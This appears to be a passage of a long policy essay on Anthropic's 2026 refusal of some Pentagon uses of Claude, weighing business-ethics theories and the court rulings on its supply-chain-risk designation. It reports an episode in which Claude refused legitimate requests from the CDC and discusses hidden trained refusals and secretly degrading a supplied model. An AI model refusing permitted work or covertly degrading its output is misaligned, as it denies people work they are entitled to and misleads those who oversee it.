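Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty's *Accountable to Whom?* (2018) argued that Palazzo and Scherer had given companies the wrong role. It distinguished a functionary, which answers to others for what it does, from a supervising authority, which holds others to account. Palazzo and Scherer wanted to make companies answer to the public, but they also gave companies a say in making rules, as timber companies have in the Forest Stewardship Council's standards for forestry. Hussain and Moriarty thought that only organisations that represent people politically should have that say. People join a campaign group because they share its aims, but mostly join a company to earn money. Making companies less powerful would not solve this, since any company under competitive pressure will tend to favour policies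 that raise its profits.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company needs less democratic authorisation than a government because it can only withhold what it sells, whereas a government can fine or imprison people who break its rules. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein made a related point about international aid charities in 2014, arguing that critics should ask whether Oxfam misuses its power rather than who elected it.

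These replies are convincing when the customer has other suppliers, but they do less to answer the worry about motives. Anthropic risked revenue by refusing, which is some evidence that profit did not drive its decision, but a company's principles may not last. Abiri gives the example of OpenAI, which announced personalised adverts in January 2026 after its chief executive had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024.

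Another reply is that the current administration does not speak for the public. Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon*, which draws on the book *Corporations and Persons*, argues that companies are responsible to the whole democratic constitutional order, not primarily to any one administration, and so have a duty to resist autocratic demands and warn the public. But the company has to decide which demands are autocratic, and Hussain and Moriarty would doubt that it is fit to judge. The duty to warn is easier to accept, because a warning leaves the public to decide what to do.

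### Market failures and human rights

Joseph Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) derives a company's duties from the reason for allowing it to seek profit. Under ideal conditions, competition leads to an efficient result, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. These conditions include well-informed buyers, prices that reflect all costs, and no seller strong enough to set the price. When one of them fails, a company can make money by leaving other people worse off, and the law won't catch every case. Heath argues that companies should not exploit such failures even when it is legal to do so.

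His rule fits Anthropic's limit on weapons use. A developer usually knows more than the buyer about how its model fails, and the contract price does not account for the harm to civilians who die because of an error. The developer avoids exploiting either problem if it tells the buyer frankly about the model's weaknesses and declines to sell it for uses where errors would kill bystanders.

Heath's rule is harder to apply to the limit on surveillance. The people under surveillance also suffer a harm they did not agree to, like people who live downwind of a factory. But here the buyer is a government that is supposed to act on their behalf. If voters and courts can hold it to that, the government has already taken the harm into account, and a supplier that sells to it is not exploiting a market failure. If secrecy keeps voters and courts from doing so, the supplier again has a reason to refuse.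 Anthropic's case under Heath's rule therefore depends on how well American institutions oversee the intelligence agencies. Heath also thought that companies should not oppose regulation that corrects a market failure, so a company that sets its own limits should welcome a good law to replace them.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the nearest thing to an official international standard. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect human rights and companies must respect them. A company's responsibility goes beyond obeying national law, and it applies whether or not the state meets its own. However, the principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations.

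The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask more of a company the more directly it is involved in an abuse. A company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop doing so. If a business partner uses the company's product to commit an abuse that the company has not contributed to, the company should use whatever influence it has to prevent it. If it has too little influence, it should try to gain more, and if that fails, it should consider ending the relationship after weighing the harm that leaving might do. The official commentary says that a business partner can be a state.

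Anthropic has a basis for refusal that doesn't depend on a public mandate, because every company has a responsibility not to help violate people's rights, just as every driver has a responsibility not to run people over. Whelan (2012), quoted in *Habermasian Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, thought that Habermas's theory supports something close to this "do no harm" minimum, because it requires a fairly strict division of labour between companies and states. He thought it gave less support to the wider political role that Scherer and Palazzo gave to companies.

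The human rights standard doesn't match Anthropic's limits exactly. International law protects everyone's privacy, so a limit that covers only Americans is too narrow. But it forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, so it might allow some large-scale data analysis. States have not agreed that autonomous weapons inherently violate the right to life, so the objection to them under this standard rests mainly on Anthropic's claim that current models would kill the wrong people.

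### Complicity in a customer's wrongdoing

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) examines how much blame a helper deserves for somebody else's wrong. An accomplice, in their sense, knowingly contributes to the wrong without being one of the people who commit it. The blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the help contributed, how responsible the helper was for giving it and whether the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. In simplified form,

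blame = responsibility × (badness × contribution + shared purpose)

Responsibility for helping with a wrong depends on whether the helper acted freely and knew, or should have known, what the help was for. A company deserves little blame, even for a grave wrong, if the government compelled it to supply the model. If it sold freely, it can be to blame even if it hoped nobody would misuse the model, because a helper can be responsible without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

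Under Lepora and Goodin's account, a company that sold a government a model can be complicit in a wrong the government committed with it, even if a rival would have sold the same model and refusing might not have changed the outcome. The company still provided help that the government used, and Lepora and Goodin did not require that the wrong would have been impossible without that help. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore an incomplete defence, though it can reduce how much the company's contribution counts.

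A published limit reduces a company's complicity if the company has good reason to expect the customer to follow it. If the company cannot check, and the customer has a record of reading such limits narrowly, the company should know that the limit may do little to restrain the customer. Sanders and Schneier wrote that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it signed agreements with the Pentagon and with Palantir. If any of the uses Anthropic permitted were wrong, the company can hardly claim it didn't know what kind of customer it had.

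Lepora and Goodin argue that an organisation can be complicit in wrongdoing and still be right to stay. They discuss the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in Zaire in 1994, in camps that the organisers of the genocide partly controlled. Staying helped the killers, but leaving meant abandoning people who needed food. OpenAI's argument for engagement has the same structure, and it also depends on evidence that staying does enough good.

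### Whether a company can have a conscience

Amodei attributed a conscience to a company when he wrote that Anthropic could not in good conscience accede. Friedman thought that only people have responsibilities. In Friedman's view, an executive may refuse to work for a particular company and may spend his own time and money on matters of conscience, but he should not spend the owners' resources on them.

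The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can act for its own reasons, because its procedures turn the contributions of many people into a corporate decision. Philip Pettit later supported a similar view with a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company's policy is to refuse a use if and only if the model is unreliable for it and outside oversight is inadequate. Its three directors disagree.

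| | Is the model unreliable? | Is oversight inadequate? | Should the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the three directors think the model is unreliable, and most think oversight is inadequate, but two of the three would agree to the sale. If the board votes on the two reasons and then applies its policy, the company refuses. That decision is consistent with the company's stated reasons but not with what most of its directors want, so it is hard to describe as simply their decision.

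Manuel Velasquez and other critics reply that people carry out every step of such a procedure, and that a company has intentions only figuratively. Talk of corporate responsibility can also let individuals avoid blame for their own actions.

A company's standing to refuse a government does not depend on whether the company or the government is right. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* notes that one can argue for corporate obligations by starting with people's moral duties and showing that some of them override an executive's role. Taking a job doesn't free people to help with a serious wrong. If Amodei and Anthropic's board reasonably believed that a use was seriously wrong, they had grounds to withhold their help, whether or not the company itself is a moral agent.

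A person's conscience governs only their own actions, but a chief executive who acts alone also decides for colleagues and investors who may disagree. Small Wars Journal (2026) objected that a founder's conscience had, in practice, become the rule for some highly consequential uses of technology. OpenAI's promise to let employees opt out of Pentagon work protects individual consciences without committing the company to refuse the work. A refusal on behalf of the whole company deserves more respect if it follows from an established policy. Anthropic's did, since both limits were in its terms before the dispute began.

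### Four ways to withhold help

A company can decline a sale, sell under a published limit, switch off a service the government is already using, or keep supplying the product while secretly making it worse. None of the theorists considered exactly these cases, so the entries in the table are inferences from each test.

| Basis of the test | Declining a sale | Selling with a published limit | Switching off a service in use | Secretly degrading a product |
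|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' interests | Allowed if the owners approve | Allowed if the owners approve | Allowed only if the contract permits it | Forbidden as fraud |
| Stakeholders | Allowed after considering everyone affected | Allowed after considering everyone affected | Hard to justify if people depend on the service | Forbidden because it manipulates the customer |
| Citizens' rights | Best supported where the state leaves a right unprotected | Best supported where the state leaves a right unprotected | Only to stop a serious violation | Unsupported, since citizens cannot see or challenge it |
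| Public reasoning | Allowed if the company defends it publicly | Allowed if the company defends it publicly | Needs notice and public reasons | Forbidden because nobody can debate a secret |
| Market failures | Allowed unless it exploits market power | Allowed, and it informs the buyer | Forbidden if it exploits the buyer's dependence | Forbidden because it exploits the buyer's ignorance |
| Human rights | Required if selling would contribute to abuse | Sufficient only if the limit is likely to work | A last resort after weighing the harm | Unsupported, and possibly harmful itself |

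Every test lets a company decline a sale in at least some circumstances, but the tests differ on whether a company is ever obliged to. Suppose the owners want a lucrative contract that is legal but would contribute to human rights abuse. Under Friedman's test, the executive should accept it unless ethical custom forbids it, whereas the Guiding Principles require the company to refuse. The principles also hold a published limit to a stricter standard, because a clause that the company cannot monitor may protect nobody.

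Switching off a service is different from declining to provide one, because the customer already relies on it, and soldiers or civilians could die if the company withdraws a model during an operation. The contract also matters. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a government cloud contract that bars the suppliers from denying service to particular government bodies or stopping it because of a boycott. A company that signs such a clause has given up much of its standing to withdraw later, even if it was free to turn the contract down. A company that reserves the right to stop if the customer breaks the rules, as Altman said OpenAI would, has warned the customer, but it should still consider who would be hurt.

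No test justifies a company in secretly degrading a model it supplies to a government. An open refusal leaves the government free to look elsewhere and lets the public judge the company's reasons. If the company instead pretends to supply a working product, the government doesn't know to look elsewhere, and the faulty model could kill people whom nobody meant to endanger. There may be exceptions under a criminal regime. Oskar Schindler's arms factory reputedly made almost no usable shells for the German army, and few people think he wronged the army by doing so. But unlike Anthropic, which refused openly, Schindler could not have done so and survived.

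The distinction also applies to the trained refusals that worried the D.C. Circuit. A refusal is a published limit built into the software if the developer tells the Pentagon what the model will decline to do and allows testing before deployment, but it is a hidden defect if the developer conceals it. A company can therefore train its limits into a model and keep its standing, as long as it discloses them.

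### Suppliers without an equal rival

Companies have more freedom to refuse when customers can easily go elsewhere. Friedman had little objection to a proprietor acting on conscience, partly because a small business rarely has monopoly power and so can place little burden on anyone else. A company that makes the only adequate model can burden others heavily. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI models to telecommunications hardware as critical infrastructure, and treats policy on autonomous weapons as a question for governments, not vendors.

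The common law has long required innkeepers and carriers to accept any traveller who could pay, because someone turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. This is the best precedent for requiring a dominant AI company to serve the state, but the Pentagon, unlike a stranded traveller, can pay for a new supplier, build its own system or ask Congress for the power to compel service. It is also a dominant buyer and can punish a company that refuses. Even a duty to serve all customers on equal terms would not obviously require a company to drop limits that apply to all of them.

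Market power also strengthens the moral arguments both for and against refusing. If no rival can do the work, the supplier's help contributes more to any wrong, so it has a stronger reason to refuse on grounds of complicity. Its refusal is also more likely to prevent the use. But that brings the refusal closer to deciding public policy, which Hussain and Moriarty thought companies should not do. In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to refuse but made it harder to claim that it was acting as an ordinary seller.

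A company in this position can reduce the conflict by setting few limits, explaining them and helping the customer find a replacement. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Heath's rule would also bar a dominant supplier from using its position to demand other things, such as a higher price or protection from competitors.

A joint refusal by all the leading developers raises the same problem, because together they would have power that none has alone. It could also break antitrust law. In 1983, lawyers in Washington who defended poor people accused of crimes agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal. AI companies that refused on principle would not be asking for money, so a court might treat them differently. It would be safer for each company to announce its own limits and let its rivals decide for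 themselves whether to follow.

### What a public benefit charter adds

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* quotes the company describing its purpose as "responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity.

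Friedman's objection largely doesn't apply to a public benefit corporation, because its shareholders have agreed in advance that directors may give up some profit for the purpose stated in the charter. An executive who does so is following the shareholders' instructions, provided the sacrifice really serves that purpose.

A public benefit charter is a much weaker answer to Hussain and Moriarty. Under Delaware law, the stated public benefit does not give directors a duty to members of the public, and only shareholders with a minimum stake, usually 2%, can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. A person whom the Pentagon used Claude to watch could not bring such a suit. The founders wrote the purpose and the investors accepted it, so the directors have permission from shareholders to pursue it but no authority from the public. The purpose is also too broad to settle the dispute, since OpenAI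 can argue that strengthening a democratic army benefits humanity too.

OpenAI's operating company is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so this legal form cannot explain why the two companies acted differently. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute part of the difference to the bodies that control the companies. A trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's board exists to keep the company to its mission and takes none of its profits. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's entire board and may receive profits from the company to spend on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment to areas such as health. OpenAI can therefore present a Pentagon contract as income for good causes, which Anthropic can't easily do. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two companies and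 one dispute, and their leaders' opinions could also explain the difference.

Neither arrangement lets the public choose the people in charge. Anthropic's trustees select their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. California's attorney general, an elected official, oversees OpenAI's foundation, which connects it somewhat more closely to the public. But his job is to ensure that a charity keeps to its purposes, and that gives OpenAI no mandate from voters on how the Pentagon should use AI.

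## What American courts have decided

A company can have the right to refuse a government and still lose in court over how the government responds. Anthropic has won one such case and lost another, with the courts applying different statutes to the same refusal. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the Trump administration had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic's products.

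### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and designations under each are challenged in different courts. As Hickey explained on the legal site Lawfare, a company excluded under Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly. The older law, Section 3252 of Title 10, has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary civil suit in the Northern District of California. In the same suit, it challenged the president's order and Hegseth's post of 27 February.

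| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon can protect | Its national security systems | A wider range of information technology |
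| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute before a designation | Normally required, with 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2-1 |

Neither court has authority over the other. The Ninth Circuit in San Francisco hears appeals of Judge Lin's rulings, and the government appealed her 26 March preliminary injunction there on 2 April. It didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

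### Retaliation for speech

Judge Lin decided the case on summary judgment, meaning she found no material fact in dispute, so the case did not need a trial. Her reasons are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government didn't contest the deterrent effect but argued that remarks connected with a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on government use of frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract depends on it.

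Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March, which contains the government's entire rationale, gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It said it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused silently. Judge Lin replied that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without a security complaint, and that officials first mentioned a designation after the dispute became public. Government lawyers had also written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model, whatever rights the Pentagon had under its contract. Lin took this as a concession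 that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

The timing is weaker evidence than she suggested. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, but also on the day Hegseth's deadline expired, and his ultimatum had demanded new contract terms, not silence. The dates fit anger about the refusal as well as anger about the publicity. The breadth of the punishment is harder to explain as a purchasing decision, because concern about military systems was no reason to stop the federal housing finance regulator from using Claude.

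Courts allow the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they weigh the speaker's interest against the government's interest in running its operations. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply, because a ban that covers every agency and extends to private companies' dealings is an exercise of sovereign power, not a contracting decision. She thought Anthropic would win even under the test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

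Judge Lin also relied on outside evidence of the deterrent effect. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of rival AI companies who supported Anthropic argued that the punishment would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

### Lack of notice

The Fifth Amendment entitles a company to due process before the federal government deprives it of liberty or property. Damage to a company's reputation doesn't count as such a deprivation unless the company also loses a legal right, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In 1971, the Supreme Court found both elements in a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them alcohol. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic's case also met the test, because the government had formally labelled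 the company an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Judge Lin thought earlier notice would have mattered, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael mainly warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company could have corrected him quickly, since it has no access to a model after delivery.

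The government may sometimes act first and hear objections later, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's assets before the group can move them. Judge Lin saw no comparable urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it had time to ask questions if it was worried about future models. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a Chinese military company, and the court held that the government must normally give notice before applying such a label.

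### The definition of a supply chain risk

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Congress had worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code from global supply chains. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She reasoned that if an official could label a supplier an adversary because he found it hard to trust, the definition would not limit him.

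The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Hegseth asserted that no such measure was available, but the record contains no discussion of alternatives, including the obvious one of ending the contract in the usual way. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

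His account of the danger then changed. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Judge Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. She added that the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, its new model, made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

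This is the most secure part of her ruling because it relies largely on documents and dates that the government did not dispute, and because an appeals court could uphold it without deciding whether officials were punishing speech or refusal.

### The contractor boycott and the claim Anthropic lost

The government conceded that no statute allowed the part of Hegseth's post that barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic. It asked Judge Lin to ignore that part, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant to order something beyond his powers. She declined because he had never withdrawn the order, law firms were warning their clients about it, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that disobeyed.

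She also held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they cut off Claude on the president's instructions. She rejected the same claim against five agencies that had taken only interim steps and four that had taken no part.

Anthropic lost its broadest argument, that the president had neither statutory nor constitutional authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Such claims go back to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A future president might therefore be able to order agencies to avoid a particular supplier, as long as the order was not punishment for the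 supplier's speech.

### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the ban

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to Anthropic from the start. In March the company asked it to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly.

The D.C. Circuit judges based their decision on which side would suffer more from a mistaken interim order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They did not rule on whether the designation was legal. But in the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department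 of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, whereas Judge Lin traced it to the company's speech.

At the 19 May hearing, the government argued that the military could not rely on a supplier that might withdraw its model at any time over "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model. The government later conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so unpredictability cannot explain why only Anthropic received the designation.

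### Katsas on "otherwise manipulate"

Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, and Rao joined it. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate", which appears twice in Section 4713. The section covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add a harmful function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The interference must be done so "as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function.

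Anthropic argued that because the definition includes "sabotage" and "maliciously", manipulation must also involve a bad motive. Katsas answered that the word "manipulation" doesn't always imply one. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which he thought changes the product's design in a way that affects what it can do. 24tv.ua's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*, a Ukrainian account of the ruling, adds that the majority thought "deny" could describe withholding some of Claude's abilities from the government. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the test, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". RedState reported that he called manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty".

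The wording supports him. A supplier can extract data without malice, so not everything in the list implies a bad motive. Congress also wrote "an adversary" in Section 3252 and "any person" in Section 4713, and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. The majority therefore had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252.

If any change that limits a product's function counts as manipulation, "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing, and judges usually avoid readings that make words redundant. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's statements described different threats, though he accepted that such statements are not decisive.

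The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, had argued that Section 4713 defines risk in technical and operational terms. That argument is a good answer to a designation based on hostile press statements, but it is less helpful against Katsas's reasoning, because training a model to refuse requests is a technical act with operational effects.

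His reading also covers other frontier developers, since they too train their models to refuse some requests. A secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judges tend to defer to the executive on those questions, so the definition would do little to protect other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned contractors that the ruling could turn a law traditionally associated with hostile suppliers into one used against domestic companies with inconvenient restrictions.

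### The evidence about refusals

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might train Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Anthropic had admitted it builds restrictions into the model. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also cited times when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved the problems.

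In the California case, the government repeatedly cited one such episode, in which the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The episode is fair evidence that trained refusals can interfere with legitimate government work, but not that Anthropic had used them to enforce its limits on surveillance and weapons. For the Pentagon, those limits existed only in the contract. The majority's conclusion therefore depended on a prediction about what Anthropic might do next.

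Outside parties disagreed about how far judges should defer to such predictions. Nearly 150 former judges told the D.C. Circuit that courts should not defer simply because the executive invokes national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). The D.C. Circuit docket lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including former military service secretaries, investors and Catholic theologians. The only brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president.

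Thayer later criticised Judge Lin's ruling too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed with her that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

### Speech and notice in the D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's speech and due process claims. This is harder to reconcile with the California ruling than the difference over definitions, because the constitutional rules are the same under every procurement statute.

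The courts were, however, judging different government actions. Judge Lin reviewed an order to every agency and a boycott of Anthropic by contractors, which together looked like an attempt to make an example of the company. The designation before the D.C. Circuit covered only the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it. A judge could reasonably find that retaliation explained the wider punishment but that the Pentagon would have imposed the narrower one anyway. But the same official issued both designations on the same day, and it would be odd if only one was retaliatory.

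The rules on notice also differed. When an agency head finds an urgent national security interest, Section 4713 lets the agency act at once and hear the company afterwards. Hegseth made that finding in March, and on 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision. Anthropic then filed a second petition to make sure the court could also review the June decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions.

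In its March request, Anthropic objected to the finding of urgency because the Pentagon had immediately banned its contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. The government can reply that its operations depended on Claude, so it could not remove the model overnight. That explains the delay, but if the Pentagon could tolerate the danger for six months, it had time to write to the company and give it a few weeks to answer.

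### Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. Trump appointed the two judges in the majority. Henderson had joined the April order that left the designation in force, but at the May hearing she called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

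A case summary published with the D.C. Circuit docket describes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would mean she agreed with the majority on the central question, which is hard to reconcile with her remark in May, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

### Control over a deployed model

By the time the courts ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could control a model already running on Pentagon systems. This concession badly damaged the government's case in California but hurt it much less in Washington.

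Section 3252 is about sabotage. A supplier that cannot reach a running model could sabotage it only by hiding a flaw in a later version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it, and the government gave Judge Lin no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. It argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin concluded that, without a technical danger specific to Anthropic, the government was relying on little more than the company's public criticism.

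Under Katsas's reading of Section 4713, Anthropic's influence over the design was enough, and the government did not have to show secrecy or control after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority also relied on the company's theoretical ability to issue updates. But according to the California record, an update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon can test and reject.

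Judge Lin had good evidence that the Pentagon tests its models, but neither court considered that no test can cover every situation and that a rare refusal might appear only in combat. That is a reason for caution about any supplier's model, and the government never showed that Anthropic's needed more caution than the others. The Pentagon's right to reject a replacement is also less useful if its existing model is falling behind those of its adversaries, so the D.C. Circuit's worry about future versions is reasonable. But that worry would also be a reason to buy from several suppliers or to demand disclosure of trained refusals.

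The Pentagon said that ending its own contract would not keep Anthropic out of other contractors' products. Judge Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has excluded.

### What the rulings leave open

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's freedom to buy from another company. Judge Lin's injunction allows the government to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and she did not hold that it must accept the company's terms. Thayer, on the government's side, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

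Neither court was asked to decide whether the government can force an AI company to supply its model. The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and Judge Lin treated Hegseth's threat to do so only as evidence that he did not believe the company was dangerous. Because she based her free speech ruling on retaliation, she did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protects a developer's choices in training a model.

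The courts have also left the moral question open. Judge Katsas could praise Anthropic's intentions and still rule against it because motive did not matter under his reading of the Act. Judge Lin protected the company's right to argue for its limits in public, whether or not those limits were wise.

Together, the rulings protect what a supplier says about its limits more than the limits it builds into its product. A developer that wants a limit to work has good reason to train it into the model, but the D.C. Circuit has made this a ground for excluding defence suppliers. A supplier that keeps the limit only in its contract may also be excluded, since the Pentagon can say it fears the supplier will later train the limit into the model.

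### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In such a rehearing, called *en banc*, the court's active judges reconsider a three-judge panel's decision. A majority of the active judges must vote to take the case, and they seldom do. The government opposed the request on 18 November.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but a divided panel and a broad new reading of a little-tested statute make a rehearing more likely than usual. The request was still pending when he wrote.

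The Section 4713 designation remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they may use it elsewhere, and the designation does not apply to civilian agencies. In California, Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider boycott and the president's order to all agencies. National Law Review had found no further action in that case by 12 October.

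## Whether either approach can bind a government customer

The two courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that insists on a limit, not on whether the limit works. A customer can still break a restriction it has signed, by accident or on purpose. The supplier then has to discover the breach, persuade somebody that it was one, and have a way to respond. Software that blocks forbidden requests spares the supplier most of this work, as long as the customer leaves it in place.

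Anthropic had a plain prohibition and no means of checking whether the Pentagon kept to it. OpenAI accepted weaker wording and promised technical safeguards.

### A prohibition Anthropic could not check

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude nor switch off a model it had delivered. If someone had told the company about a breach, it could only have complained, stopped supplying the Pentagon or withheld the next model.

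Anthropic also supplied Claude to its users indirectly, through platforms such as Palantir's. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a model arrives inside another company's product, the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses it. Some of the relevant rights may be in a separate contract between the developer and the platform company. Anthropic might therefore have had to complain to Palantir before it could complain to the Pentagon.

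After an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A strike that a human had approved would not have violated either of Anthropic's limits. But a company that cannot find out whether its model helped choose a target also has no way to check whether a human approved the strike.

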